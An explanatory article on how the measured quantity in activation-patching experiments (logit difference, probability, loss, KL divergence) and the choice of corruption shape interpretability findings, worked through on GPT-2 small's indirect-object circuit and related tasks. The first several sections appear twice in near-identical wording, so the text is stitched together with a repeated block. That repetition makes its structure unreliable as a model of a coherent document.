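# How the choice of measured quantity shapes interpretability findings

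## What does an interpretability experiment measure?

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that tries to explain what a neural network does in terms of the computations inside it. Developers design the training process for a network such as a large language model, but nobody designs the procedures the trained network ends up using, and these are mostly unknown. Researchers want to understand them partly for practical reasons, such as monitoring AI systems for dangerous behaviour or predicting what they will do in new situations. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) divides the work into three steps: break the network into parts, form a hypothesis about what each part does, and test the hypothesis.

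The researcher makes a choice at each of those steps, and several published conclusions about how models work have changed when the choice changed. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) consider it so basic that what a researcher infers about a mechanism depends on how they measured it that they call this "Principle 0" and put it before their five numbered principles for the field. Knowing the parts of an experiment and following one from start to finish helps explain why.

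### The parts of a transformer

Most of this work concerns transformers, the type of network behind current language models. A transformer takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next token. The usual description of its internal workings follows *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021).

The model first turns each token into a vector, which is just a list of numbers. That vector is the starting value of the residual stream, a running total that the model keeps at every token position. A series of layers then updates the total. Each layer has an attention part and an MLP part (short for multi-layer perceptron), and both do the same thing in outline: read the stream, compute something, add the result back in. After the last layer, the stream at any position is therefore a plain sum:

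final stream = starting vector + everything the attention parts added + everything the MLPs added

The attention part of a layer consists of several attention heads that work in parallel. Each head moves information between positions by taking a weighted mix of what the stream holds at the current and earlier tokens, transforming it, and adding the result to the stream at the current token. A head "attends to" a token when it gives that token a large weight. MLPs work on one position at a time. Their hidden units are called neurons, and a layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has numbers at each position. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) illustrates this division of labour with the Golden Gate Bridge, where a head brings "Golden Gate" and "Bridge" together at one position and an MLP combines them into something specific to that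 bridge.

At the end, the model multiplies the final stream by a matrix that yields one raw score, a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Training also uses a loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A researcher can use the logits, the probabilities or the loss from a single run as the observable, the quantity that an experiment records.

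The model discussed most often below is GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019. It has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, a residual stream 768 numbers wide, and 124 million parameters. Much of its appeal is that it is tiny by current standards, so anyone can run an experiment on all 144 heads. Papers label a head by layer and number, counting both from zero, so 9.6 is head 6 in layer 9.

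### Mary, John and the drink

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) introduced indirect object identification (IOI), a task that many later studies have used as a test bed. For example, a model that reads "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" has to predict the indirect object, "Mary", as the next word. John, the subject, appears twice. The researchers built their prompts from 15 templates, filling in random names, places and objects.

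Across 100,000 such prompts, GPT-2 small gave the correct name a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3% of the time. The mean logit difference (the correct name's logit minus the wrong name's) was 3.56, and the mean probability of the correct name was 49%. A logit difference of 3.56 makes the correct name roughly 35 times as probable as the wrong one, so nearly all of the remaining probability goes to words that are neither name. Someone who saw only the 49% might wrongly conclude that the model gets half the sentences wrong.

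Wang and colleagues then reported a circuit, a small set of parts and connections said to carry out a behaviour. It has 26 heads in seven classes. In its main path, duplicate token heads signal that "John" has occurred before. S-inhibition heads (S for subject) carry that signal to the end of the sentence, where it steers attention away from John. Name mover heads (9.6, 9.9 and 10.0) attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output. Two further heads, the negative name movers (10.7 and 11.10), instead lower the logit of the name they attend to.

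### One patching experiment

The standard tool for finding such heads is activation patching, which involves copying a part's activation from one run of the model into another and recording how the output changes. Zhang and Nanda (2023) applied it to IOI in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* and stated every setting they used.

1. Run the model on the clean prompt, "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and save the output of every head. The logit difference, Mary minus John, is well above zero.
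2. Run it on a corrupted prompt in which the second "John" becomes "Mary". The right answer is now "John", so the logit difference, still counted as Mary minus John, is well below zero.
3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite the output of one head with the value saved in step 1. Everything downstream of that head computes as usual from the altered stream.
4. Work out how much of the gap the patch closed: (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted). With made-up values of 3.5 for the clean run, −3.5 for the corrupted run and −1.4 for the patched run, that gives 2.1 / 7, or 0.3. A score of 1 means full restoration, 0 means no effect, and a negative score means that the patch moved the output further from the clean answer.
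5. Do this for all 144 heads, average over 500 prompts, and count a head as detected if its effect lies two standard deviations or more from the mean effect.

Seven heads passed, all from the circuit that Wang and colleagues had described. Heads 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 and 9.9 had positive effects, and the two negative name movers had negative effects. But two of the circuit's three name movers, the heads that do the copying, did not pass.

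In ablation, a simpler relative of patching, the researcher replaces a part's output with zero, an average or a value from some other input, and looks at what breaks. This tests whether the part is necessary for the behaviour, whereas patching a clean value into a corrupted run tests whether the part is enough to restore it. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses a toy circuit to show why one result does not imply the other. Suppose a part C needs correct signals from both A and B. Restoring A alone does not fix the output, since B is still wrong, but breaking A alone ruins it. If C needs only one of the two signals, restoring A is enough, and breaking A alone does no harm.

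The name movers are close to the one-is-enough case. When Wang and colleagues ablated all three at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads, which they named backup name movers, took over. Bayat Makou, Böge and colleagues (2026) found a similar result when they reproduced the study in *MURANO*. These three heads had the strongest effects in favour of the correct name in their patching sweep, but ablating all three slightly raised the logit difference, from 3.484 to 3.520. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) says that strong evidence for a circuit should show both that patching restores the behaviour and that ablation destroys it. The name movers would fail the ablation half, even though Wang and colleagues showed that each of them copies the attended name more than 95% of the time.

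### What the researcher had to choose

Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, write the quantity behind both procedures as an indirect effect:

IE = m(x | z = z₁) − m(x | do(z = z₂))

Here x is the input, z is a part of the model, z₁ is the value z takes without intervention, z₂ is the value the researcher puts in its place, and m is the number recorded at the output. (Zhang and Nanda subtract in the opposite order, so that restoring the right answer counts as positive.) The network determines z₁, but the researcher has to choose x, z, z₂ and m, how to average the results, and how large an effect must be to count.

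| Choice | What Zhang and Nanda did | Another defensible option |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour and prompts (x) | IOI sentences from the templates | Sentences in which both names occur twice |
| Partition (z) | One head, at all token positions | One head at the last position; a layer; a neuron; a direction |
| Intervention (z₂) | Clean value into a run with the second name swapped | Corrupted value into a clean run; an average; zero |
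| Observable (m) | Logit difference | Probability; loss; accuracy |
| Averaging | Mean over 500 prompts | A separate mean for each template |
| Threshold | Two standard deviations from the mean effect | A fixed minimum effect |

*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) calls one complete set of choices a specification. Its list of choices differs slightly from the table (for instance, it includes the random seed). It allows an option only if a published implementation already uses it, which is a workable definition of "defensible". A conclusion's choice dependence is how much it changes when one defensible observable, partition or intervention replaces another.

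Even choices that seem routine, such as which prompts to use, can matter a great deal. Wang and colleagues added a sentence that mentions Mary again ("Mary had a good day") before John hands anything over. A human reader would hardly notice the change, but the mean logit difference dropped from 3.55 to 1.23, and the model preferred the wrong name 23% of the time. A circuit for IOI is therefore a circuit for the task as defined by a particular set of prompt templates.

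The partition, or how a researcher divides the model into parts, has no obvious default either. Layers, heads and neurons are the units that engineers built, but Sharkey and colleagues warn that networks do not naturally divide into these units, since single neurons and heads often respond to several unrelated things. Elhage and colleagues point out that the residual stream has no preferred axes, so rotating it, along with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, would not change the model's behavior. This is a reason to study directions, which are weighted combinations of units treated as one feature. Researchers must also decide whether to study parts singly or in groups. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (2026) exchanged heads between runs at the last token position only and looked for the smallest sufficient set. For GPT-2 small, that set was three of the four S-inhibition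 heads and included no name movers.

Averaging over prompts is easy to overlook. A head that raises the logit difference by one on half of the prompts and lowers it by one on the other half has a mean effect of zero, so it would not stand out in a plot of mean effects.

### Should careful measurements agree?

One can reasonably argue that the choice of measured quantity shouldn't matter much. A trained network's weights stay the same from one experiment to the next, and a researcher can read or overwrite any number inside it, which no neuroscientist can do with a brain. On this view, two careful researchers studying the same model on the same task should reach the same answer, and if they don't, one of them has presumably made a mistake.

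Heimersheim and Nanda discuss the pitfalls of particular metrics at length, but they still expect that "all metrics should agree" when researchers test a finished hypothesis about a circuit. Many results also replicate. In *From Correlation to Cause* (2026), head-by-head patching at the last position ranked heads 9.9, 9.6 and 10.0 highest and gave 10.7 a strong negative score, as the earlier literature would predict. The experiment took about seven minutes on an ordinary processor.

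The argument goes wrong, I think it is fair to say of most versions of it, at the words "the same answer".

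## What does an interpretability experiment measure?

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, a branch of AI research, try to explain what a neural network does in terms of the computations inside it. Developers design the training process for a network such as a large language model, but they don't design the procedures that the trained network uses, and for the most part nobody knows what those procedures are. Researchers want to find out partly for practical reasons, such as monitoring AI systems for dangerous behaviour or predicting what they will do in new situations. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) divides the work into three steps: break the network into parts, form a hypothesis about what each part does, and test the hypothesis.

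Researchers have to make a choice at each of those steps, and several published conclusions about how models work have changed when that choice changed. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) state that whatever a researcher infers about a mechanism depends on how they measured it. They consider this so basic that they call it "Principle 0" and put it before their five numbered principles for the field.

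### The parts of a transformer

Most of this work concerns transformers, the type of network behind current language models. A transformer takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next token. The description below follows *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021).

The model first turns each token into a vector, which is just a list of numbers. That vector is the starting value of the residual stream, a running total at every token position. A series of layers then updates the total. Each layer has an attention part and an MLP part (short for multi-layer perceptron), and both do the same thing in outline: read the stream, compute something, add the result back in. After the last layer, the stream at any position is therefore a plain sum:

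final stream = starting vector + everything the attention parts added + everything the MLPs added

The attention part of a layer consists of several attention heads, which work in parallel. A head moves information between positions. It takes a weighted mix of what the stream holds at the current and earlier tokens, transforms it, and adds it to the stream at the current token. When a head gives a token a large weight, researchers say it "attends to" that token. MLPs work on one position at a time. Their hidden units are called neurons, and a layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has numbers at each position. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of the Golden Gate Bridge, where a head brings "Golden Gate" and "Bridge" together at one position and an MLP combines them into a representation specific to that bridge.

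The model multiplies the final stream by a matrix to produce one raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. Developers train the model to lower its loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. A single run therefore produces logits, probabilities and a loss, and a researcher can use any of them as the observable, the quantity that an experiment records.

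Interpretability experiments often use GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019. It has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, a residual stream 768 numbers wide, and 124 million parameters. Much of its appeal is that it is tiny by current standards, so testing all 144 heads takes little compute. Papers label a head by layer and number, counting from zero, so 9.6 is head 6 in layer 9.

### Mary, John and the drink

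*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien et al., 2022) introduced indirect object identification (IOI), a task that many later studies have used as a test bed. Given the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", a model should complete it with "Mary", the indirect object. John, the subject, appears twice. The researchers built their prompts from 15 templates, filling in random names, places and objects.

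GPT-2 small gave the correct name a higher logit than the wrong one on 99.3% of 100,000 such prompts. The mean logit difference (the logit of the correct name minus that of the wrong name) was 3.56, and the mean probability of the correct name was 49%. A logit difference of 3.56 makes "Mary" roughly 35 times as probable as "John", so nearly all of the remaining probability goes to words that are neither name. Someone who saw only the 49% might mistakenly conclude that the model gets half the sentences wrong.

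Wang and colleagues then reported a circuit, a small set of parts and connections that, on their account, carries out the behaviour. It has 26 heads in seven classes. In its main path, duplicate token heads signal that "John" has occurred before. S-inhibition heads (S for subject) carry that signal to the end of the sentence, where it steers attention away from John. Name mover heads, numbers 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output. Two further heads, 10.7 and 11.10, which Wang and colleagues call negative name movers, instead lower the logit of the name they attend to.

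### One patching experiment

The standard tool for finding such heads is activation patching, in which researchers copy the activation of one part of the model from one run into another and record how the output changes. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) applies it to IOI and specifies every setting.

1. Run the model on the clean prompt, "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and save the output of every head. The logit difference, Mary minus John, is well above zero.
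2. Run it on a corrupted prompt in which the second "John" becomes "Mary". The right answer is now "John", so the logit difference, still counting Mary minus John, is well below zero.
3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite the output of one head with the value from step 1. Everything downstream of that head computes as usual from the altered stream.
4. Work out how much of the gap the patch closed: (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted). With made-up values of 3.5 for the clean run, −3.5 for the corrupted run and −1.4 for the patched run, that gives 2.1 / 7, or 0.3. A score of 1 means full restoration, 0 means no effect, and a negative score means that the patch moved the output further from the clean answer.
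5. Do this for all 144 heads, average over 500 prompts, and count a head as detected if its effect lies at least two standard deviations from the mean effect.

Seven heads passed, all of them in the circuit that Wang and colleagues had described. Five had positive effects (5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 and 9.9), and the two negative name movers had negative effects. But 9.6 and 10.0, two of the three heads that do the actual copying, did not pass.

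Ablation is a simpler relative of patching in which the researcher replaces a part's output with zero, an average or a value from some other input, and looks at what breaks. It tests whether the behaviour can do without the part, whereas patching a clean value into a corrupted run tests whether the part is enough to restore the behaviour. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses a toy circuit to show why one result does not imply the other. Suppose a part C needs correct signals from both A and B. Restoring A alone does not restore the output, because B is still wrong, but breaking A alone ruins the output. If C needs only one of the two signals, restoring A is enough and breaking A does no harm.

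The name movers are close to the one-is-enough case. When Wang and colleagues ablated all three at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads, which they named backup name movers, took over. Bayat Makou, Böge and colleagues (2026), in *MURANO*, found the same effect when they reproduced the study. In their patching sweep, these three heads had the strongest effects in favour of the correct name, but ablating all three slightly raised the logit difference, from 3.484 to 3.520. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) sets a standard for strong evidence that includes both patching that restores the behaviour and ablation that destroys it, and the name movers would fail the ablation part. Yet when Wang and colleagues simulated each head attending fully to a single name, that name was among the five top-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, so there is little doubt about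 what these heads do in the intact model.

### What the researcher had to choose

Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, write the quantity behind both procedures as an indirect effect:

IE = m(x | z = z₁) − m(x | do(z = z₂))

Here x is the input, z is a part of the model, z₁ is its value without intervention, z₂ is the value the researcher substitutes, and m is the observable. (Zhang and Nanda subtract in the opposite order, so that restoring the right answer gives a positive value.) The network determines z₁, but the researcher must choose x, z, z₂ and m, how to average the results, and how large an effect must be to count.

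| Choice | What Zhang and Nanda did | Another defensible option |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour and prompts (x) | IOI sentences from the templates | Sentences in which both names occur twice |
| Partition (z) | One head, at all token positions | One head at the last position; a layer; a neuron; a direction |
| Intervention (z₂) | Clean value into a run with the second "John" swapped | Corrupted value into a clean run; an average; zero |
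| Observable (m) | Logit difference | Probability; loss; accuracy |
| Averaging | Mean over 500 prompts | A separate mean for each template |
| Threshold | Two standard deviations from the mean effect | A fixed minimum effect |

*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) calls one complete set of choices a specification. Its list of choices differs slightly from the table (it includes the random seed, for instance), and it includes only options that a published implementation already uses. That is a workable meaning for "defensible". A conclusion's choice dependence is how much it changes when one defensible observable, partition or intervention replaces another.

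Some choices that seem minor, such as the wording of the prompts, matter a great deal. Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence that mentions Mary again ("Mary had a good day") before John hands anything over. The mean logit difference dropped from 3.55 to 1.23, and the model preferred the wrong name 23% of the time. An extra sentence about John had no such effect. An IOI circuit is therefore a circuit for the task as defined by a particular set of prompt templates.

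The partition, the way a researcher divides the model into parts, has no obvious default either. Layers, heads and neurons are the units that engineers built, but Sharkey and colleagues warn that networks do not naturally divide along those lines, since single neurons and heads often respond to several unrelated things. Elhage and colleagues point out that the residual stream has no preferred axes, so rotating it along with every matrix that touches it would not change the model's behavior. This is a reason to study directions, which are weighted combinations of units that researchers treat as one feature. Researchers must also decide whether to take parts singly or in groups. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (2026) exchanges heads between runs at the last token position only, and finds that the smallest sufficient set for GPT-2 small consists of three of the four S-inhibition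 heads and no name movers.

Averaging over prompts can hide effects, and this is easy to overlook. If an attention head raises the logit difference by one on half of the prompts and lowers it by one on the other half, its mean effect is zero, so a plot of mean effects would show it as having none.

### Should careful measurements agree?

One can reasonably argue that the choice of measured quantity should not matter much. A trained network's weights stay the same from one experiment to the next, and a researcher can read or overwrite any number inside it, which no neuroscientist can do with a brain. On this view, two careful researchers studying the same model on the same task should reach the same answer, and if they don't, one of them has presumably made a mistake.

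Heimersheim and Nanda discuss the pitfalls of particular metrics at length, but they still expect that when researchers test a finished hypothesis about a circuit, "all metrics should agree". Many results do replicate. In *From Correlation to Cause* (2026), patching each attention head at the last position gave heads 9.9, 9.6 and 10.0 the highest scores and head 10.7 a strongly negative score, as the earlier literature would predict.

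Researchers cannot read a head's importance directly from a model. *Mechanistic Tomography* (2026) points out that they have to measure a component's effect, which they do as the difference between two runs, one of them created for the purpose. Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) found in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* that activation patching estimates a mix of the effect passing through a component and interaction effects, which reflect how far that component's influence depends on the state of the others.

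When two interpretability experiments on the same neural network seem to disagree, they may have measured different quantities, or at least one may be wrong, and it can be hard to tell which. The same thing happens with measurements of lakes. Lake Superior has more than twice the surface area of Lake Baikal, but Baikal holds about twice as much water. Which lake is bigger depends on whether size means area or volume, and more careful surveys will not settle that. But if two surveyors report different areas for Superior, at least one of them has made a mistake.

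### Three strengths of the claim

The later cases will be judged against three versions of the claim that the choice of measured quantity shapes the finding. These versions differ greatly in strength, and Zhang and Nanda's IOI experiments include an example of each.

In the extreme case, the choice of measured quantity can logically determine the result before any head is patched. Suppose the corrupted prompt replaces all three names with unrelated ones, and the observable is the probability of "Mary". In the corrupted run, that probability averages about 0.0005. Because probabilities cannot go below zero, no head can have a mean effect lower than −0.0005, so the measurement can barely register a head that works against the correct answer. Zhang and Nanda detected neither negative name mover this way, but they could detect them using logit difference on the same prompts.

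In a weaker version, the choice makes one result more likely without ruling out the other, and one has to run the experiment to find out which occurs. Zhang and Nanda repeated their sweep with the second "John" left alone and the first two names corrupted instead. With logit difference as the observable, they detected all three name movers and both negative name movers, but none of the S-inhibition heads that had stood out before. Arithmetic did not guarantee this result. Their explanation is that patching traces whatever differs between the two prompts, so a different corruption traces different information through the model.

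The choice of measured quantity may also leave the answer unchanged. In the original setting, with the second "John" corrupted, Zhang and Nanda tried two ways of corrupting it (swapping the name, or adding random noise to its vector) and three observables: logit difference, probability, and a measure of how far the whole output distribution moves. Heads 5.5, 7.9, 8.6 and 10.7 passed the threshold in all six combinations. This agreement is better evidence than one combination could give, but it covers only the range they tried. When they corrupted the first two names instead, heads 5.5, 7.9 and 8.6 passed in none of the six combinations, and 10.7 passed only when the observable was logit difference.

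## Why do logit difference, probability and loss rank the same components differently?

Every observable in those sweeps reduces the same output, a list of 50,257 logits, to one number. Each observable discards different information, so two of them can rank the same heads differently even when both are calculated correctly. In Mahale's experiments on GPT-2 small, the choice of observable accounted for more changed conclusions than any other single choice.

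### Six ways to score one output

Let s(t) be the logit of token t, and suppose the right answer is "Mary" and the wrong one is "John". The sums run over every token j in the vocabulary. P is the model's output distribution before an intervention, and Q is the distribution after it.

| Measure | Formula | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | P(Mary) = exp(s(Mary)) / Σ exp(s(j)) | Large changes in the logits when P(Mary) stays close to 0 or 1 |
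| Logit difference | s(Mary) − s(John) | Anything that moves both names equally; every other token |
| Log probability | ln P(Mary) = s(Mary) − ln Σ exp(s(j)) | Further gains once P(Mary) is close to 1; which rival tokens lost out |
| Loss | −ln P(token that came next) | The same as log probability; also, on average, gains and losses that cancel |
| KL divergence | Σ P(j) × ln(P(j) / Q(j)) | Whether the change helped or did harm |
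| Top-1 accuracy | Share of prompts on which the right answer has the highest logit | Any change that leaves the top token in place |

Taking the logarithm of a softmax probability turns the division into a subtraction, and the amount subtracted is the same for every token. That amount cancels when we subtract one token's log probability from another's, so s(Mary) − s(John) = ln P(Mary) − ln P(John). A component that raises both names' logits by the same amount therefore leaves the logit difference unchanged.

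Researchers often average loss over all the tokens in ordinary text, so it reflects everything the model does rather than a single task. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the model's whole output distribution before and after an intervention. It is zero if the distribution stays the same and positive otherwise, even if the model's answer improves.

### A worked example with two heads

Imagine a model whose vocabulary has only three tokens: Mary, John and "other". On some prompt, their logits are 5, 2 and 0. Head A adds 4 to the logits of both names, while head B lowers Mary's logit by 2. Removing each head in turn gives these results:

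| | Intact model | Without head A | Without head B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logits (Mary, John, other) | 5, 2, 0 | 1, −2, 0 | 7, 2, 0 |
| Probability of Mary | 0.947 | 0.705 | 0.992 |
| Logit difference | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Log probability of Mary | −0.055 | −0.349 | −0.008 |
| Loss | 0.055 | 0.349 | 0.008 |
| KL divergence from intact model | 0 | 0.27 | 0.06 |
| Top token | Mary | Mary | Mary |

Head B ranks first by logit difference, and head A has no effect on that measure. Head A ranks first by probability, loss or KL divergence, with an effect four to seven times as large as head B's. Neither head changes accuracy. It is hard to say which head is more important, because head A makes the model output a name and head B makes the choice of name less certain.

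Probability and loss can also rank head B first. Suppose John's logit is 6 instead of 2, so the model now predicts the wrong name. Removing head A only lowers the probability of Mary from 0.268 to 0.245, but removing head B raises it to 0.731. Loss and KL divergence now rank head B first too. Removing head B even changes accuracy, because Mary becomes the top token. The effects on the logit difference are still 0 for head A and 2 for head B.

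Probability and loss agree in both versions. On a single prompt with one right answer, they must at least agree on direction, since the loss rises whenever the probability of the answer falls. But they can rank components differently when averaged over several prompts. Suppose the model gives the right answer a probability of 0.9 on each of two prompts. Removing head A lowers this to 0.4 on both prompts, while removing head B lowers it to 0.01 on one prompt and leaves the other at 0.9. Mean probability falls by 0.5 for head A and 0.445 for head B, so head A looks slightly more important. Mean loss rises by 0.81 for head A and 2.25 for head B, so head B looks nearly three times as important, because loss rises steeply as the probability of the right answer approaches zero.

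### Zhang and Nanda's comparison

Researchers used to choose what to measure separately for each task. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) lists the choices in earlier circuit studies, including logit difference for indirect object identification (IOI), a difference in probability for a task about years, and negative log probability for repeated text. Effects from different papers were therefore often in different units.

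Zhang and Nanda made the first systematic comparison of such choices in activation patching. Besides IOI, they used four other tasks:

| Task | Example | Model | Parts patched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual recall | "The Eiffel Tower is in" | GPT-2 XL, with checks on GPT-2 large and GPT-J | MLPs |
| Greater-than | "The war lasted from the year 1745 to the year 17" | GPT-2 small | Attention heads |
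| Docstring | Naming the next argument in a Python function's documentation | A four-layer model without MLPs | Attention heads, by token position |
| Arithmetic | Addition, subtraction and multiplication | GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters | MLPs, at the last token |

When Zhang and Nanda replaced all three names, they could not detect either negative name mover by probability, because a probability cannot fall below zero. The same problem arises in the ordinary IOI setting, which swaps only the second name. There the probability of the original answer averages 0.03 in the corrupted run, so no head can have a mean effect below −0.03. The detection threshold, two standard deviations below the mean, is −0.027. To meet it, a head would have to remove nearly all of the remaining probability. The negative name mover 11.10 had an effect of −0.022, so it was not detected by probability, although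 it was detected with logit difference and with KL divergence.

Zhang and Nanda also detected fewer components with probability than with logit difference on other tasks. On greater-than, with swapped tokens, they detected five heads using logit difference and only three of those using probability. Using KL divergence, they detected four of the five and also flagged head 10.7, the other negative name mover from IOI, as working against the answer. On the docstring task, they detected seven combinations of head and position using logit difference but only two using probability. Those two, heads 3.0 and 3.6 at the last position, were detected with every observable and both kinds of corruption, and earlier work had identified them as the heads that move the answer into place.

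On factual recall, the choice of metric changed how important the last token of the subject appeared relative to its middle tokens. Kevin Meng and colleagues had proposed in 2022 that models retrieve facts in the middle-layer MLPs at that last token (the end of "Eiffel Tower", say). Zhang and Nanda divided the total patching effect at the last token by the total at the middle tokens. With swapped subjects, the ratio was 4.33 by probability and 1.22 by logit difference. With noise added to the subject instead, it was 1.74 by probability but 0.77 by logit difference, meaning that the middle tokens had the larger total effect. Each pair of ratios came from the same patched runs, so the differences within each pair come entirely from how the researchers scored the output.

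Dividing by a small number can also exaggerate a pattern. In their work on arithmetic, Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan used a measure that includes the rise in the right answer's probability divided by its probability in the corrupted run. If a patch raises that probability from 0.001 to 0.01, the gain is less than one percentage point, but this part of the score is 9. Zhang and Nanda reproduced the very sharp peak that this measure gives when the numbers in the prompt are swapped, and traced it largely to the tiny denominator.

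The choice between corrupting the input with noise and with token swaps matters just as much. A swap, such as "The Colosseum" for "The Eiffel Tower", leaves a normal sentence, whereas the noise has three times the spread of the token vectors. In GPT-2 XL, noise produced a clear peak in the MLP effects around layer 16, which largely disappeared with swaps. The noise peak was two to five times as high as the swap peak, depending on how many layers Zhang and Nanda patched at once. On arithmetic in GPT-J, swaps instead gave peaks up to four times as sharp as noise did for addition and subtraction, and the two methods nearly matched for multiplication. On the greater-than task, heads 7.10 and 9.1 were the only ones Zhang and Nanda detected with both methods under all three observables.

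Their explanation is that noise puts the model into states that never occurred in training, and they tested this on IOI. On clean prompts, the name movers give 58% of their attention to the right name. With noise on the second "John", they give 26% to Mary, the right name, and 21% to John. Restoring the clean outputs of the S-inhibition heads recovered 104% of the logit difference after a swap, but only 49% after noise. Noise also made head 0.10 look harmful by probability and KL divergence, even though Wang and colleagues had shown that it helps by signalling the repeated name.

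This is good evidence that noise disturbs the IOI circuit. It is weaker evidence about the peak in factual recall, which Zhang and Nanda do not call an illusion. Noise removes nearly all the model's information about the subject, including that it is a landmark, whereas swapping in another landmark removes only the information about which landmark it is. This difference may explain some of the gap.

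Meng and colleagues patched several neighbouring MLP layers at once. Zhang and Nanda compared this with patching each layer alone and adding up the effects. They corrupted the input with noise and measured probability, as in the original work, and found that the peak effect of patching a window together was 1.40 times the sum for windows of three layers, 1.75 times for five and 1.59 times for ten. Patching single layers showed only a weak peak at layer 15. The layers in a window may do something together that none does alone, or patching them together may stop corrupted information from passing between them.

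Probability could produce such a surplus even if the layers don't interact. Suppose there are only two possible answers and the right one starts 4 logits behind, at a probability of 0.018. Each of two layers, on its own, adds 2 logits and raises the probability to 0.119. Together they add 4 logits and raise it to 0.5. The joint gain in probability is 0.482, or 2.4 times the sum of the separate gains, even though the layers' effects on the logits only add. This cannot be the whole explanation, since Zhang and Nanda typically found a surplus of at least 20% across metrics, including logit difference. But it makes the probability figures hard to interpret as evidence that layers interact.

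"Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models" recommends corrupting prompts by swapping tokens, measuring logit difference, and patching single layers before trying windows of several layers. Its experiments used models of up to 6 billion parameters and patched only clean activations into corrupted runs.

### The case for logit difference

Heimersheim and Nanda recommend recording several measures, but they trust logit difference (or the difference in log probability, which is the same thing) most when the measures disagree. Their main reason is that each component's output adds some amount to the logit difference, because the final residual stream is a sum of these outputs and the logits are a nearly linear function of it. For example, a head that always lowers the logit of a repeated name by 1 adds 1 to the logit difference in Mary's favour, whatever the other heads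 have done.

The effect of a logit change on probability, by contrast, depends on the starting probability. As they point out, adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40. In the toy model, removing head B added 2 to Mary's logit, which raised her probability by 5 percentage points when John's logit was 2 and by 46 when it was 6.

They illustrate this by patching GPT-2 medium one layer after another on the prompt "The Eiffel tower is located in the city of". The rank of the right answer jumps around layer 15 and is otherwise flat. Its probability jumps around layer 17, where the logit difference rises only modestly, and its log probability levels off after that. A researcher looking for the layer that produces the answer "Paris" could therefore pick 15 or 17, depending on which metric they plotted. Accuracy and rank can also mislead when several components contribute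 to the answer, because they credit only the one that happens to push it over the threshold. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) likewise argues that logit difference reflects a patch's success better than the share of predictions the patch flips.

The argument from linearity is strongest for components near the end of the model, because an early head's output also changes what later heads do, and those changes need not add up. The backup name movers, for example, contribute more when the name movers are missing, so the effects of removing heads one at a time do not sum to the effect of removing them all. Logit difference avoids the distortion from softmax, but not distortions earlier in the model.

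Logit difference can give a good score to a patch that destroys the model's output. When the corrupted prompt swaps the names, the logit difference is about as negative in the corrupted run as it is positive in the clean run. A patch that set every logit to zero would bring the difference to zero, which counts as 50% recovery, as Nanda notes in *Attribution Patching*. The probability of "Mary" would show the damage, because it would fall to about 1 in 50,000. Log probability can mislead in a different way, since the log probability of "Paris" can rise just because a patch has lowered the logit for "Rome". Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise looking at the individual logits as well as their difference.

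This is the best argument for recording several measures. Doing so adds little computation, because running the model takes far more than scoring its output. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest keeping one table with a row for each patching experiment and a column for each measure. They add that agreement among measures is stronger evidence than any one of them, though how much stronger depends on which measures agree. Probability, log probability and loss for the same answer on the same prompt can be calculated from one another, so their agreement adds almost no evidence. Agreement among logit difference, KL divergence and the separate logits adds more, because these measures can fail in different ways.

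Quite different measures sometimes agree on which components matter. *Weight Patching* (2026) compared KL divergence with a measure taken inside the network, the similarity of an internal vector to a reference vector. In Llama-3.1-8B, a much larger model than GPT-2 small, the two measures gave nearly identical maps of important heads and neurons. The comparison covers only one task and relies on inspecting the maps by eye.

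### Heads that work against the right answer

Logit difference can overrate a circuit that leaves out heads like B, which lower the right answer's score. Such a circuit can match or beat the full model's logit difference while missing half of the components that help. Conmy and colleagues avoid this by scoring circuits with KL divergence, which penalises any departure from the full model's output in either direction. Their algorithm, ACDC, works backwards from the output and deletes each connection whose removal raises the KL divergence by less than a set threshold. They checked how well it recovered circuits that people had found by hand. Recovery on IOI was worse when they optimised logit difference instead, but on the docstring task, they got high performance with that task's own measure. So no single measure is best here, and the test favours whatever earlier researchers could find with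 their own measures.

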